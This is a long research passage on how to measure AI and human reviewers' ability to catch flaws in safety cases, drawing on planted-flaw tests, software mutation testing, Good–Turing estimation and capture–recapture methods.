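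The models found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 per cent when told to cross-check claims against results, tables and figures. Their scores barely distinguished good papers from bad. On unaltered manuscripts, human reviewers gave clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear accepts 6.8, while the models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group, including the rejects. An AI editor read the reviews and the manuscript and decided whether to accept. It agreed with the conference's decision 60.6 per cent of the time, exactly as often as a simple rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. Both models are well behind current ones, so the figures are weak evidence of what AI reviewers can do now, but the same questions apply to any review process in which one party writes comments and another decides.

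### Comparing reviews with and without the flaw

A rejection counts as a catch in a simple planted-flaw test even if the reviewer would have rejected the unaltered case too. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, avoid this problem by measuring what the flaw changes:

1. They took 133 papers that major AI conferences had accepted and had a language model map the reasoning in each, from results to conclusions to main findings.
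2. The model made up to three flawed copies of each paper, breaking a different link in each. It might turn a correlation into a causal claim, for example, or shrink a large improvement to a marginal one.
3. Another model made four copies with harmless edits, such as British spelling for American or a different layout.
4. AI reviewers reviewed the original and all the copies.
5. Dycke and Gurevych compared each copy's review with the original's, looking at how much it discussed the soundness of the research, what share of its statements were positive, and the overall score.

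If a reviewer notices broken logic, the flawed copies should change its reviews more than the harmless edits do. The difference was not statistically significant on any of the three measures for any AI reviewer tested. To check that the method could detect a difference, the study also included constructed reviews that mentioned the flaw and lowered the score, and these differed significantly on all three measures.

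The harmless edits are an important control because AI reviews vary a great deal even when the changes to a text don't matter. When a reviewer assessed both an original and its harmlessly edited copy, only 27 to 57 per cent of the points made in either review appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. Without the control, a tester could easily mistake this variation for a response to the flaw.

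For safety cases, a tester could compare the rejection rates for flawed versions and originals. If a reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the flawed versions and 60 per cent of the originals, the planted flaws raised the rejection rate by only 30 percentage points. A reviewer who rejects 95 per cent of cases at random would score about zero on this measure. The two versions of a case should go to different people, or to separate sessions of an AI model, so that no reviewer can find the flaw by comparing them.

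Averages over a whole review can miss a catch, though, because a reviewer could name the flaw in one comment out of ten and hardly change the tone or the score. Fang and colleagues looked for explicit mentions of flaws from the same dataset and found rates from 2 to 27 per cent across systems. Dycke and Gurevych also used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. They argue that a reviewer whose output is unaffected by such controlled flaws will also fail on real papers, but that one whose output does change may still do badly on them.

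### How the scoring rule changes the rate

In *FLAWS*, each model listed up to ten passages that might contain the planted error, with the most serious first. The catch rate depends heavily on how many of these passages the scorer considers:

| Passages considered | GPT-5 | DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 39.1% | 35.2% | 23.4% |

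Grok 4 beats DeepSeek when scored on one guess but clearly loses when scored on ten, partly because it usually listed only four or five passages while DeepSeek listed nine. So even a ranking of models, which planted-flaw tests are good for, can depend on the scoring rule. Extra guesses also take time to check. GPT-5 listed about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person checking all of them would read about 22 for each planted error found, although some of the other passages may point to real mistakes.

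The scorer also has to decide whether a comment matches a planted flaw. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which planted five errors in each of 30 documents, matched comments to errors with an automatic points system. A comment earned three points for citing the right line, up to four for sharing keywords with the description of the error, and one for naming the right type of error. Two points were enough for a match, so a comment on the right line could count as a catch whatever it said. A comment that correctly identified a defect nobody planted counted as a false alarm. Alharbi's stricter rule required the review to identify both the location and the nature of the error.

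Catch rates can be much lower when an objection must give the right reason to count. In a side study on Indian solar power regulations, Shah and colleagues scored the same replies in two ways. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, caught 62 per cent of flawed answers if any objection counted and 33 per cent if the objection had to give the right reason. For Gemma 4 26B, the figures were 76 and 24 per cent. In their main test, the stricter rule hardly changed the results for stronger models, and GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 flaws under either rule. The stricter rule was also hard to automate, since a human annotator agreed with the scoring program on only 35 of 50 replies.

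Even a good automatic scorer limits what a test can show. Xi and colleagues compared their automatic scorer with 253 judgements on which two human annotators agreed, and it was wrong on seven, or about 3 per cent. That error rate hardly matters when the catch rate is 39 per cent. But in a test meant to show no misses among 299 flaws, it would produce about eight wrong scores, so people would have to check the results by hand.

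Some planted flaws are harmless. Annotators who checked a sample of edits for Dycke and Gurevych judged that 90.2 per cent damaged the paper's soundness, though they often disagreed about individual edits. In *FLAWS*, one of the 58 errors that annotators checked was invalid. If 10 of 100 planted flaws are harmless, a reviewer who objects only to real flaws can score at most 90. A reviewer who scores 95 must have objected to at least five harmless edits, and could be the worse reviewer despite the higher score.

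An edit can also be impossible to catch. If the tester changes a number everywhere it appears, the document may be consistent but false, and nobody could tell from the text alone. Alharbi guarded against this by leaving evidence in each manuscript that contradicted the planted error. With a safety case, the tester also needs to check that the planted error is fatal. The miscounted survey response in Anthropic's risk report, for example, was a real and detectable error but not a fatal one. A reviewer who notices such an error and still accepts the case has made the right decision, but a tester who labelled the error fatal would record a miss.

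## Checking whether the catch rate carries over to natural flaws

In 1972 Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting errors in a program to estimate how many natural errors it contains. Suppose a tester plants 100 errors, and a debugger who doesn't know what they are finds 95 of them, along with 19 natural errors. If the debugger is equally good at finding natural errors, those 19 are 95 per cent of the natural errors, so the program started with 19/0.95 = 20 and one remains.

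But natural errors may be harder to find. If the debugger is half as likely to find a natural error as a planted one, it finds only 47.5 per cent of the natural errors, so the program started with 19/0.475 = 40 of them, and 21 remain. The debugger's results are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which estimate is right.

Mills's estimate depends on an assumption of equal detectability, meaning that a reviewer is as likely to find a natural error as a planted one. Anyone who applies a 95 per cent catch rate from a planted-flaw test to real safety cases makes the same assumption.

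Biologists had long used a similar method to count fish. They tag some, release them and see what share of the next catch has tags. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, credits the software version to internal memoranda by Mills and gives an example. A program has 80 natural and 20 planted errors, and a debugger finds 25 of them. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate is 80 natural errors, which is correct. If 4 are planted, the estimate is 105, and if 6 are, it is 63. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate correct confidence limits for this kind of chance variation. But those limits don't account for planted errors being easier or harder to find than natural ones, which would bias the estimate however many errors the tester planted.

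The Air Force report concedes that equal detectability "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". Some errors are easy for any debugger to find, while others are hard. If many of the natural errors are hard to find, the method in effect counts only the easier ones and underestimates the total.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an early test of Mills's assumptions. The researchers made 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs, each with one planted error, and measured difficulty by how long a program ran before it failed. Both the planted and the natural errors varied widely in difficulty, which the researchers took as support for one of the method's assumptions. But two groups of errors can both range from easy to very hard and still differ in average difficulty, which the catch rate depends on.

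### Reviewers tested on both kinds of flaw

The most direct check is to give the same reviewers planted and natural flaws in the same documents. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, did this for the code that engineers use to design computer chips. He wanted to know how well AI models could review such code without running it. The test worked as follows:

1. Mahmud collected 114 designs. Each had a specification, a correct module that passed a simulation and a buggy module that failed it.
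2. In 97 of the designs, the bug was a mistake that a language model had made while trying to write correct code. In the other 17, engineers had inserted the fault by hand.
3. The reviewer saw the specification and one of the two modules, and judged whether the module was correct.
4. For 42 of the designs with a language model's mistake, Mahmud also had an artificial bug, made by one small change to the correct module, such as swapping one operator for another.

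Twelve AI models reviewed both kinds of bug in those 42 designs, making 504 judgements on each kind. They missed the real bug in 28 judgements (5.6 per cent) and the artificial one in 9 (1.8 per cent). Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than artificial ones.

The models caught 98 per cent of artificial bugs and 94 per cent of real ones, so their miss rate was about three times as high for real bugs. They wrongly rejected about the same share of correct modules in both conditions. The odds that an accepted module is flawed depend on the miss rate, so someone who used the artificial bugs to estimate those odds would get about a third of the true figure.

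The 504 judgements cover only 42 designs, and several models may have missed the same bug, so the evidence is weaker than the number of judgements suggests. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on artificial ones. The other eleven models still missed more real bugs (19) than artificial ones (5).

Mahmud suggests that the artificial bugs were easier to catch because each changed one visible symbol in otherwise good code, whereas a language model's bugs are in code the model generated to look right. If that is the reason, the gap could be at least as wide for safety cases, because their authors write to persuade, and an author who has overlooked a hazard will usually write the whole document as if it did not exist.

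Some supposed natural flaws turn out not to be flaws. Mahmud started with 120 designs and later found that six of the "buggy" modules had no logical error and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Most models had seemed to miss 30 to 50 per cent of the bugs from one source, but this apparent weakness disappeared when he removed the six modules. A tester who uses natural flaws in safety cases could make the same mistake if the reference review is wrong.

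Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, found a much larger gap in reviews of scientific papers. They had a language model map the claims and evidence in 257 AI papers and planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a paper's main claims. Their review system, which has a model read the paper three times before it writes a review, caught more than 70 per cent of the contradictions that directly affected a main claim. They then gave the system papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error. Its reviews raised a problem similar to the one in the withdrawal note for 26 per cent of these papers, and matched the note exactly for 16 per cent.

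Several differences besides the origin of the flaws could explain the drop:

- **Field:** Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, whereas Teo and colleagues had designed the system for machine learning papers.
- **Withdrawal notes:** Some notes are vague. One said only that there was a flaw in Lemma 9. The system's review questioned the proofs of Lemmas 7 and 9, and the AI model that did the scoring refused to count this as an exact match.
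- **Kind of flaw:** A planted contradiction conflicts with something else in the paper, so a careful reader can find it by comparing passages. A wrong step in a proof may not contradict anything on the page.

The planted contradictions also had giveaways. People who checked 50 of them judged that 34 per cent did not fit the sentences around them, though only 8 per cent sounded obviously AI-generated. On the other hand, the scoring model marked only about 87 per cent of correct catches as correct in a check, so the 70 per cent figure may be slightly low.

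The fall from 70 to 26 per cent shows that a system can score high on planted flaws and low on real errors, but it doesn't measure how much harder natural flaws are to catch. The system's lead also shrank. It caught about four times as many of the gravest planted contradictions as the next best system, but its catch rate on withdrawn papers was less than twice as high under either matching rule. A better comparison would use errors planted in mathematics papers, described in notes as vague as those for the real errors, and scored by the same rule.

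### When artificial faults are a good substitute

Software engineers have studied this question for decades, because they often judge a test suite (a set of automatic checks on a program) by how many artificial faults it detects. Each faulty copy of the program, called a mutant, contains one small change, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign in place of a minus. Some of their results are much more favourable to planted flaws.

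In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) used Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines with 38 recorded real faults. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and ran them on the real faults and on a sample of mutants. On average, the suites detected 75 per cent of the mutants and 77 per cent of the real faults, so Mills's assumption was almost exactly right for this program.

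Andrews and colleagues also studied seven small programs with faults planted by hand. The test suites' detection rate was on average 22 percentage points lower for these faults than for the mutants. One reason is that the people who prepared the programs had discarded about 38 per cent of the candidate faults as too easy to detect and another 18 per cent as too hard. Catch rates on planted flaws can therefore underestimate a reviewer's ability as well as overestimate it. The deliberately hard errors in *FLAWS* probably lead to underestimates too.

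Only one of the eight programs had real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports that Namin and Kakarla replicated the study on that program with a different tool for making mutants, and found only a weak correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

Just and colleagues used 357 real faults from five Java programs, totalling 321,000 lines of code, and about 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added a test that exposed it. If the improved suite also detected more mutants, they counted the fault as coupled to the mutants. This was true of 73 per cent of the faults. They also generated some 35,000 test suites automatically and found that the suites detecting more mutants tended to be better at detecting real faults.

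The other 27 per cent of faults matter more for safety cases. Better rules for making mutants could have covered some of them, but 17 per cent of all the faults had no counterpart among the mutants and no obvious rule that would produce one. In most of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. An unsupported inference in a safety case is more like a wrong algorithm than a mistyped symbol. A test that plants only small local changes would leave out such flaws, and its catch rate would not show that they were missing.

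Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, challenged the correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. Larger test suites detect more mutants and more real faults simply because they have more tests. In nine C and Java programs, the correlation was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20 when they were the same size. Fewer than 1 per cent of the mutants behaved like the real fault in the same program.

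They still found mutants useful for improving tests. Among test suites of equal size, the 10% that detected the most mutants were clearly better than average at detecting most of the real faults. But mutants can help improve tests even if the share detected is not an accurate measure of how many real faults escape.

The number of objections a reviewer raises could have the same effect as the size of a test suite. A reviewer who lists 40 problems per case will probably find more planted flaws and more natural ones than one who lists five, so reviewers' scores on the two kinds of flaw would correlate even if planted flaws were poor imitations of natural ones. Comparing reviewers who raise similar numbers of objections would remove this effect.

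A test suite detects a fault when the program gives a wrong output, whether or not the faulty line looks suspicious, but someone reading an argument can notice that a sentence is out of place. Mahmud's experiment is therefore probably a better guide to the review of safety cases than the results on test suites, although his longest module had only 134 lines.

### Reweighting by flaw class

Part of the gap between planted and natural flaws comes from the mix of classes, and a tester can correct for this part. Suppose a reviewer catches 98 per cent of errors of commission, where the case contains something wrong, and 30 per cent of omissions, where it lacks something it needs. The overall catch rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each class's share of the flaws:

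overall catch rate = (share of commissions × 0.98) + (share of omissions × 0.30)

The table shows the result for different shares of omissions. The last column assumes that half of all submissions are flawed, that each flawed case has one fatal flaw, that the reviewer rejects a flawed case only when they find the flaw, and that they accept 90 per cent of sound cases.

| Omissions as a share of flaws | Overall catch rate | Risk after acceptance |
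|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 91% | 8.9% |
| 40% | 71% | 24% |

A tester who plants 95 errors of commission and 5 omissions would report a catch rate of about 95 per cent. If omissions make up 40 per cent of the flaws in real cases, the same reviewer catches 71 per cent of those flaws, and the risk after acceptance is more than four times as high as the test implies.

Omissions are a realistic example because they are easy to leave out of a test and, as in Litvak's test, hard to catch. In the example where four tenths of the flaws are omissions, they make up 96 per cent of the flaws that the reviewer misses. Training the reviewer to catch every error of commission would raise the overall catch rate only from 71 to 72 per cent, whereas doubling the catch rate for omissions would raise it to 83 per cent.

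The 1977 Air Force report contains an early version of this idea, which it calls proportional seeding. In its example, a program has 1,900 natural errors, of which 60 per cent are easy, 30 per cent medium and 10 per cent hard. The debugger finds 40 per cent of the easy errors, 17 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, or 551 in total. If the tester plants 100 errors in the same proportions, the debugger finds 29 of them, and the estimate is 551/0.29 = 1,900, which is correct. If all 100 planted errors were easy, the debugger would find 40, and the estimate would be about 1,380, which is more than 500 too low.

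Planting flaws in natural proportions requires the tester to know those proportions in advance, and it leaves rare classes with very few flaws. If a test has ten omissions and the reviewer catches three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that class runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If omissions make up four tenths of natural flaws, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 61 to 85 per cent, even if the 98 per cent catch rate for commissions were exact. With 100 omissions and 30 catches, the range would be 67 to 75 per cent. It is usually better to plant many flaws in every class, publish the catch rate for each, and weight the rates by the natural proportions afterwards. Readers with better estimates of those proportions can then recalculate the overall rate.

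Reweighting corrects only for the mix of classes. It assumes that, within a class, planted flaws are as easy to find as natural ones, and it leaves out classes that nobody has listed. One way to test the effect of a remaining difference is to multiply the odds of missing each flaw by a fixed factor. In Mahmud's experiment, the odds of missing a bug were about 3.2 times as high for real bugs as for artificial ones. Applying this factor to both classes lowers the overall catch rate from 71 to 61 per cent. Nobody knows the right factor for safety cases, and some of Mahmud's gap may come from a different mix of bugs, so this calculation shows how sensitive the rate is to such a difference but does not correct for it.

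### Finding the natural weights

The obvious source of weights is the flaws found in past safety cases. A tester could collect these from regulators' comments, dissent reports and the differences between successive drafts, then count how many fall into each class. DeMillo and Mathur did something similar for software in *On the Use of Software Artifacts to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Mutation*, where they classified the errors that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had reported in TeX, his typesetting program. They found that simple errors of the kind that mutants imitate made up a significant share, but some errors were complex.

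Frontier AI has much less of this material. The three flaws that METR found in Anthropic's risk report, for example, are far too few to set weights. Established industries have many more cases, though a nuclear plant's safety case may not go wrong in the same ways as an AI developer's.

These records also have a bias, because they contain only the flaws that somebody found. Suppose past reviews of safety cases found 90 errors of commission and 10 omissions. It would be tempting to conclude that a tenth of flaws are omissions. But if those reviewers also caught 98 per cent of commissions and 30 per cent of omissions, Mills's method, applied to each class separately, gives a different answer:

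- **Commissions:** 90/0.98, or about 92 flaws.
- **Omissions:** 10/0.30, or about 33 flaws.

Omissions then make up about 27 per cent of all flaws, and the reviewer's overall catch rate is 80 per cent rather than 91 per cent. If the catch rate for natural omissions is below 30 per cent, the true share of omissions is even higher. A class of flaw that past reviewers never caught would not appear in the records, so this kind of correction could not account for it.

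The weights should reflect the cases that reach the reviewer, so the most useful flaws for setting them are those that only a late or outside review found. Early drafts may be full of wrong numbers that the developer's own checks remove before submission.

Without usable records, a tester can work out which weights would change the decision. If the catch rate is 30 per cent for omissions and 98 per cent for other flaws, the overall rate is above 90 per cent only when omissions make up less than about 12 per cent of flaws. Someone who needs a 90 per cent catch rate then has to judge whether omissions are plausibly that rare, which is easier than estimating their exact share.

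### Planting more realistic flaws

Undoing a correction is a good way to get a realistic flaw with a known location. Just and colleagues obtained their 357 faults this way. They searched the programs' histories for changes that fixed a fault, separated each fix from unrelated changes, and put the fault back into the corrected program. A tester could do the same with a safety case that its authors revised after a review, by reversing one correction and keeping the other improvements. The tester would then have a flaw that a real author made and a version of the case without it.

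Undoing corrections may yield few usable flaws. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 candidate changes and could use fewer than a third of them. The method also produces only flaws that somebody once noticed, and an AI reviewer may have read the published correction during training.

Another approach is to copy the pattern of a real flaw into a different document. Brown, Vaughn and colleagues (2017) did this for software in *The Care and Feeding of Wild-Caught Mutants*, building artificial faults from changes that programmers had made. For safety cases, one pattern could come from Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, which relies on a list with no evidence that it is complete. A tester could take a case that includes evidence of completeness, remove that evidence, and check whether reviewers notice.

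The text around the flaw has to change as well. If the flaw is an omitted hazard, the tester, or a writer who knows the plan, should delete it from the list of hazards and rewrite everything else that refers to it, such as a later chapter describing tests for it, so that the case reads as if its authors had never thought of it. An expert must still be able to find the flaw, from knowledge of similar systems if not from the text. People who don't know which passages are new can then try to pick them out, as the readers in Teo and colleagues' audit did. The tester should also clearly label the altered copies in their own files. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a Simon Fraser University teaching page, repeats a warning that anyone who inserts faults into software risks leaving them there.

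A planted flaw that looks natural may still be easier or harder to find than a natural one. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* raises this problem for software, where many methods make artificial faults look like real ones without checking that they also behave like them. Evaluators can check this for safety cases by also giving the reviewer natural flaws, taken from real cases that have had a reference review, and comparing the catch rates for planted and natural flaws within each class.

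Even a small set of natural flaws can expose a large gap between the catch rates on planted and natural flaws. If a reviewer catches 95 per cent of planted flaws but only 30 out of 40 natural ones, the confidence interval for the natural catch rate runs from about 59 to 87 per cent, so the planted rate clearly does not carry over. Confirming that the rate does carry over takes a larger set, because a reviewer who finds 39 out of 40 natural flaws could still have a true catch rate as low as 87 per cent.

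## Bounding the flaws that no test includes

Testers can plant only flaws they have thought of. They can delete a known hazard from a safety case and see whether reviewers notice, but any hazard that nobody has thought of is missing from both the altered and unaltered copies, and overlooking it doesn't lower a reviewer's score. Reweighting doesn't help, because it changes only the mix of flaw classes already on the tester's list.

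Testers also leave out well-known classes of flaw. Software engineers keep a public catalogue of types of security weakness, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) lists 555 types from that catalogue that appear in none of the datasets it analysed. Common types dominate those datasets, which makes test results look better than they should.

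We can still bound the effect of the missing classes. Suppose each flawed case has one fatal flaw. Let *r* be the case catch rate on the classes in the test, and *u* the share of natural flaws in other classes. The tested classes contribute (1 − *u*)*r* to the overall catch rate. The untested classes add nothing if the reviewer misses all of those flaws, and *u* if the reviewer catches them all. The overall catch rate therefore lies between (1 − *u*)*r* and (1 − *u*)*r* + *u*.

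The table gives these limits for a measured catch rate of 95 per cent. The last column assumes that half of submissions are flawed and that the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of sound cases.

| Flaws in untested classes (*u*) | Overall catch rate | Risk after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 90% to 95% | 5.0% to 9.8% |
| 15% | 81% to 96% | 4.5% to 18% |
| 40% | 57% to 97% | 3.2% to 32% |

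The two limits on the catch rate are always *u* apart. Planting more flaws of the same classes makes *r* more precise but doesn't narrow this gap. Even a reviewer with a perfect score on the tested classes could have an overall catch rate as low as 1 − *u*.

### Errors that every system missed

Litvak tried to cover a broad range of errors. He drew on existing checklists for judging research to build a taxonomy of 62 categories, from statistical errors to faulty causal claims, and used it to create the 100 errors he planted in psychology papers. The models caught his first versions too easily, so he made the errors subtler, often by deleting text. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main outcome.

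The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors. Pooling the general-purpose models raised the total to 91, and the commercial tools added only two more. Running the same model three times found no further errors, so the gain came from using different models. Every system missed the same seven omissions. Litvak made one of them by deleting a paper's statements about preregistration and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors reported only the results they liked.

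These figures are approximate because an AI model decided which comments matched which errors, and Litvak only spot-checked the results. The 100 errors also average fewer than two per category, which is far too few to measure a catch rate for each category.

Omissions are especially serious in a safety case. Claiming that a system is acceptably safe implies that the developer has dealt with every serious hazard, so a single missing hazard can leave the claim unsupported even if every sentence in the safety case is true. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) cites a major aviation accident that followed the failure of a low-altitude warning system. Analysts attributed that failure to incomplete and flawed reasoning in the safety case.

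AI reviewers seem particularly weak at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI judges transcripts of medical consultations with notes that were either intact or contained one error. When the error was an addition or alteration, eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the intact one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves no text for the model to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) supports this explanation, since models got much better at detecting deletions when a placeholder marked each gap, a cue that real reviewers don't have.

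Human reviewers may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. This is a reason to keep people in the review even when a model scores higher overall.

### Estimating the share of new classes

Litvak knew about the seven errors only because he had planted them. For natural flaws, a tester has to estimate what everyone missed. One way to estimate *u* comes from Alan Turing's codebreaking work on Enigma. I. J. Good described the method in print in 1953 and gave Turing most of the credit, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

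Suppose a tester collects 40 natural flaws from past safety cases, sorts them into classes, and finds that six are each the only member of their class. Good–Turing estimation puts the chance that the next flaw belongs to a new class at 6/40, or 15 per cent. This is the share of flaws whose class would be missing from the sample if that flaw were removed. If the planted-flaw test covers only the classes in this sample, *u* is about 15 per cent, and with a measured catch rate of 95 per cent, the overall rate could be as low as 81 per cent.

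With only 40 flaws, the estimate is rough. If three classes have exactly two members each, a common approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to about 31 per cent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stricter guarantee that holds however the flaws are distributed among classes. For 40 flaws, its margin is 83 percentage points either way, so it guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 2,600 flaws.

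The method assumes that the 40 flaws are a random sample of the flaws that future cases will contain. New technology can make this assumption false. For example, a new way of training models may create hazards that no earlier case had to address.

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the classes. If three of the six unique flaws are all hazards that the developer overlooked, putting them in one class would lower the estimate to 3/40, or 7.5 per cent. If the tester treated every flaw as its own class, the estimate would be 100 per cent. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to ideas generated by AI models, counts paraphrases of an idea as separate items, so it treats its figures as upper bounds. For safety cases, the tester should fix the classes before counting, and two flaws should share a class only if a reviewer who can spot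 one would probably spot the other.

If a class appears only once or twice in the sample, the tester may have too few examples to plant realistic versions of it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to this problem in deployed machine-learning systems by counting conditions with too little data as well as unseen ones. A tester could similarly include in *u* any class with fewer than, say, three known examples.

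### Comparing two reviewers' findings

Capture–recapture estimates how many flaws remain undetected in a particular case by comparing what two reviewers find separately. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, including 20 that the first also found. The second reviewer has then found two thirds of the first reviewer's 30. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the flaws in the case, the total is 24 ÷ (2/3) = 36. Together the reviewers have found 30 + 24 − 20 = 34, so an estimated two remain.

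In general, the estimated total is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of flaws they both found. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, explains how this method grew out of Mills's. The flaws that the first reviewer finds take the place of planted ones, so nobody has to make artificial flaws look natural. The estimate is still subject to chance, and with these counts a standard formula gives a 95 per cent interval of zero to about five remaining flaws.

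The method requires someone to decide which objections are valid and which pairs of comments describe the same flaw. If the tester misses five matching pairs, the overlap falls from 20 to 15 and the estimated number of remaining flaws rises from two to nine. Mistaken objections also raise the estimated total. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in a large computer-checked proof, where they had a complete list of which results used which others. They compared that list with a text search that was right 82 per cent of the time. Capture–recapture gave 1.22 times the true total, which is 1 divided by 0.82.

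Experts may not agree on which objections are valid. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed two experts' ratings of 171 AI-generated objections to assurance cases. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), ranged from −0.02 to 0.44 across aspects of quality.

### When reviewers have the same blind spots

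Capture–recapture assumes that one reviewer is no more likely to find a flaw if the other has found it. Suppose the case in the example has 36 flaws that either reviewer might find, and another 14 of a class that neither recognises. The reviewers would still find 30 and 24 flaws, with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be two remaining flaws, when the true number would be 16.

The estimate can also be too low when reviewers can recognise every flaw. Suppose a case has 40 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has an 80 per cent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 20 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer finds 40 flaws and about 27 of these are found by both, which gives an estimated total of 59. Together they have found about 53, so the estimate implies that six remain, but 27 actually do. The overlap is large because both reviewers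 find mostly the easy flaws.

Briand and colleagues checked such estimates against requirements documents whose defects were already known. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the methods was accurate enough. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content*, a fuller study from 2000, tried to correct the estimates using the errors measured in other inspections. This approach has theoretical limits, which the data confirmed.

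AI reviewers make the problem harder to avoid, because two sessions with the same model are not independent reviewers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, 52 per cent of the findings from a pair of reviews appeared in both when the same model wrote them, compared with 37 to 46 per cent when different models did. Suppose each review in a pair finds 30 flaws. The overlap for the same model would imply that both reviews missed about four flaws, while the overlaps for different models would imply between seven and twelve, so the case would look more thoroughly reviewed when the same model wrote both reviews.

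Different models may still make the same mistakes. The paper cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among the more accurate models, so better models will not necessarily solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes counting the contradictions that models share as a partial check. If two models both change their answer about whether a case covers a hazard when the question is reworded, both have made an error. But the check cannot detect a mistake that both models make consistently.

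A second source of evidence can help a great deal if it fails for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. He ran the agents' recorded sessions on a test system that kept a true count, and cut off two of the logs at the same time. Estimates from those two logs were on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Their 95 per cent intervals were typically less than four actions wide and contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, the intervals contained the true count in 269 runs.

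For a safety case, the equivalent would be to combine the findings of two people who read the document with those of someone who tests the system or works from incident reports. Whoever makes the estimate has to judge from the design of the review whether these sources are different enough, because the estimate does not show when they are too similar.

### Leaving a class out on purpose

A tester can also imitate an unknown class by keeping a known one from the reviewer during development. The procedure has four steps:

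1. Choose a class, such as omitted hazards.
2. Develop the reviewer's training, instructions, checklists and worked examples without it.
3. Plant flaws of that class and measure the catch rate.
4. Repeat with each of the other classes, starting again from a reviewer who has not been prepared for it.

If *h* is the average catch rate on held-out classes, the overall catch rate is about (1 − *u*)*r* + *uh*. With *r* at 95 per cent, *u* at 15 per cent and *h* at 50 per cent, that comes to 88 per cent. If *h* were unknown, the overall rate could be anywhere between 81 and 96 per cent.

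*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compares how well detectors recognise familiar and new types of security weakness. The detectors use a language model's internal activity, and the researchers trained them on four types of weakness. They measured how often each detector rated the vulnerable version of a program as riskier than the repaired version, where guessing would be right half the time. For Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, the figure was 80 per cent on types like those in training and 69 per cent on new ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 66 per cent on both. Because the size of the drop varies, it has to be measured for the particular reviewer.

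A tester who holds out only some examples of omitted hazards learns little about how the reviewer would handle a new class of flaw. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) separates weaknesses in new projects, weaknesses reported later, and new patterns within a known type. A reviewer might do well on a new example of a familiar pattern but badly on a new pattern.

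The method assumes that unknown classes of flaw are about as hard to catch as the held-out ones. The unknown classes are probably harder, because testers can hold out only classes that somebody has already recognised and described. People also cannot forget the classes they know, and a general-purpose AI model has probably read about most known classes. Using flaws discovered after the model's training data ended would partly solve this, though there may be very few of them.

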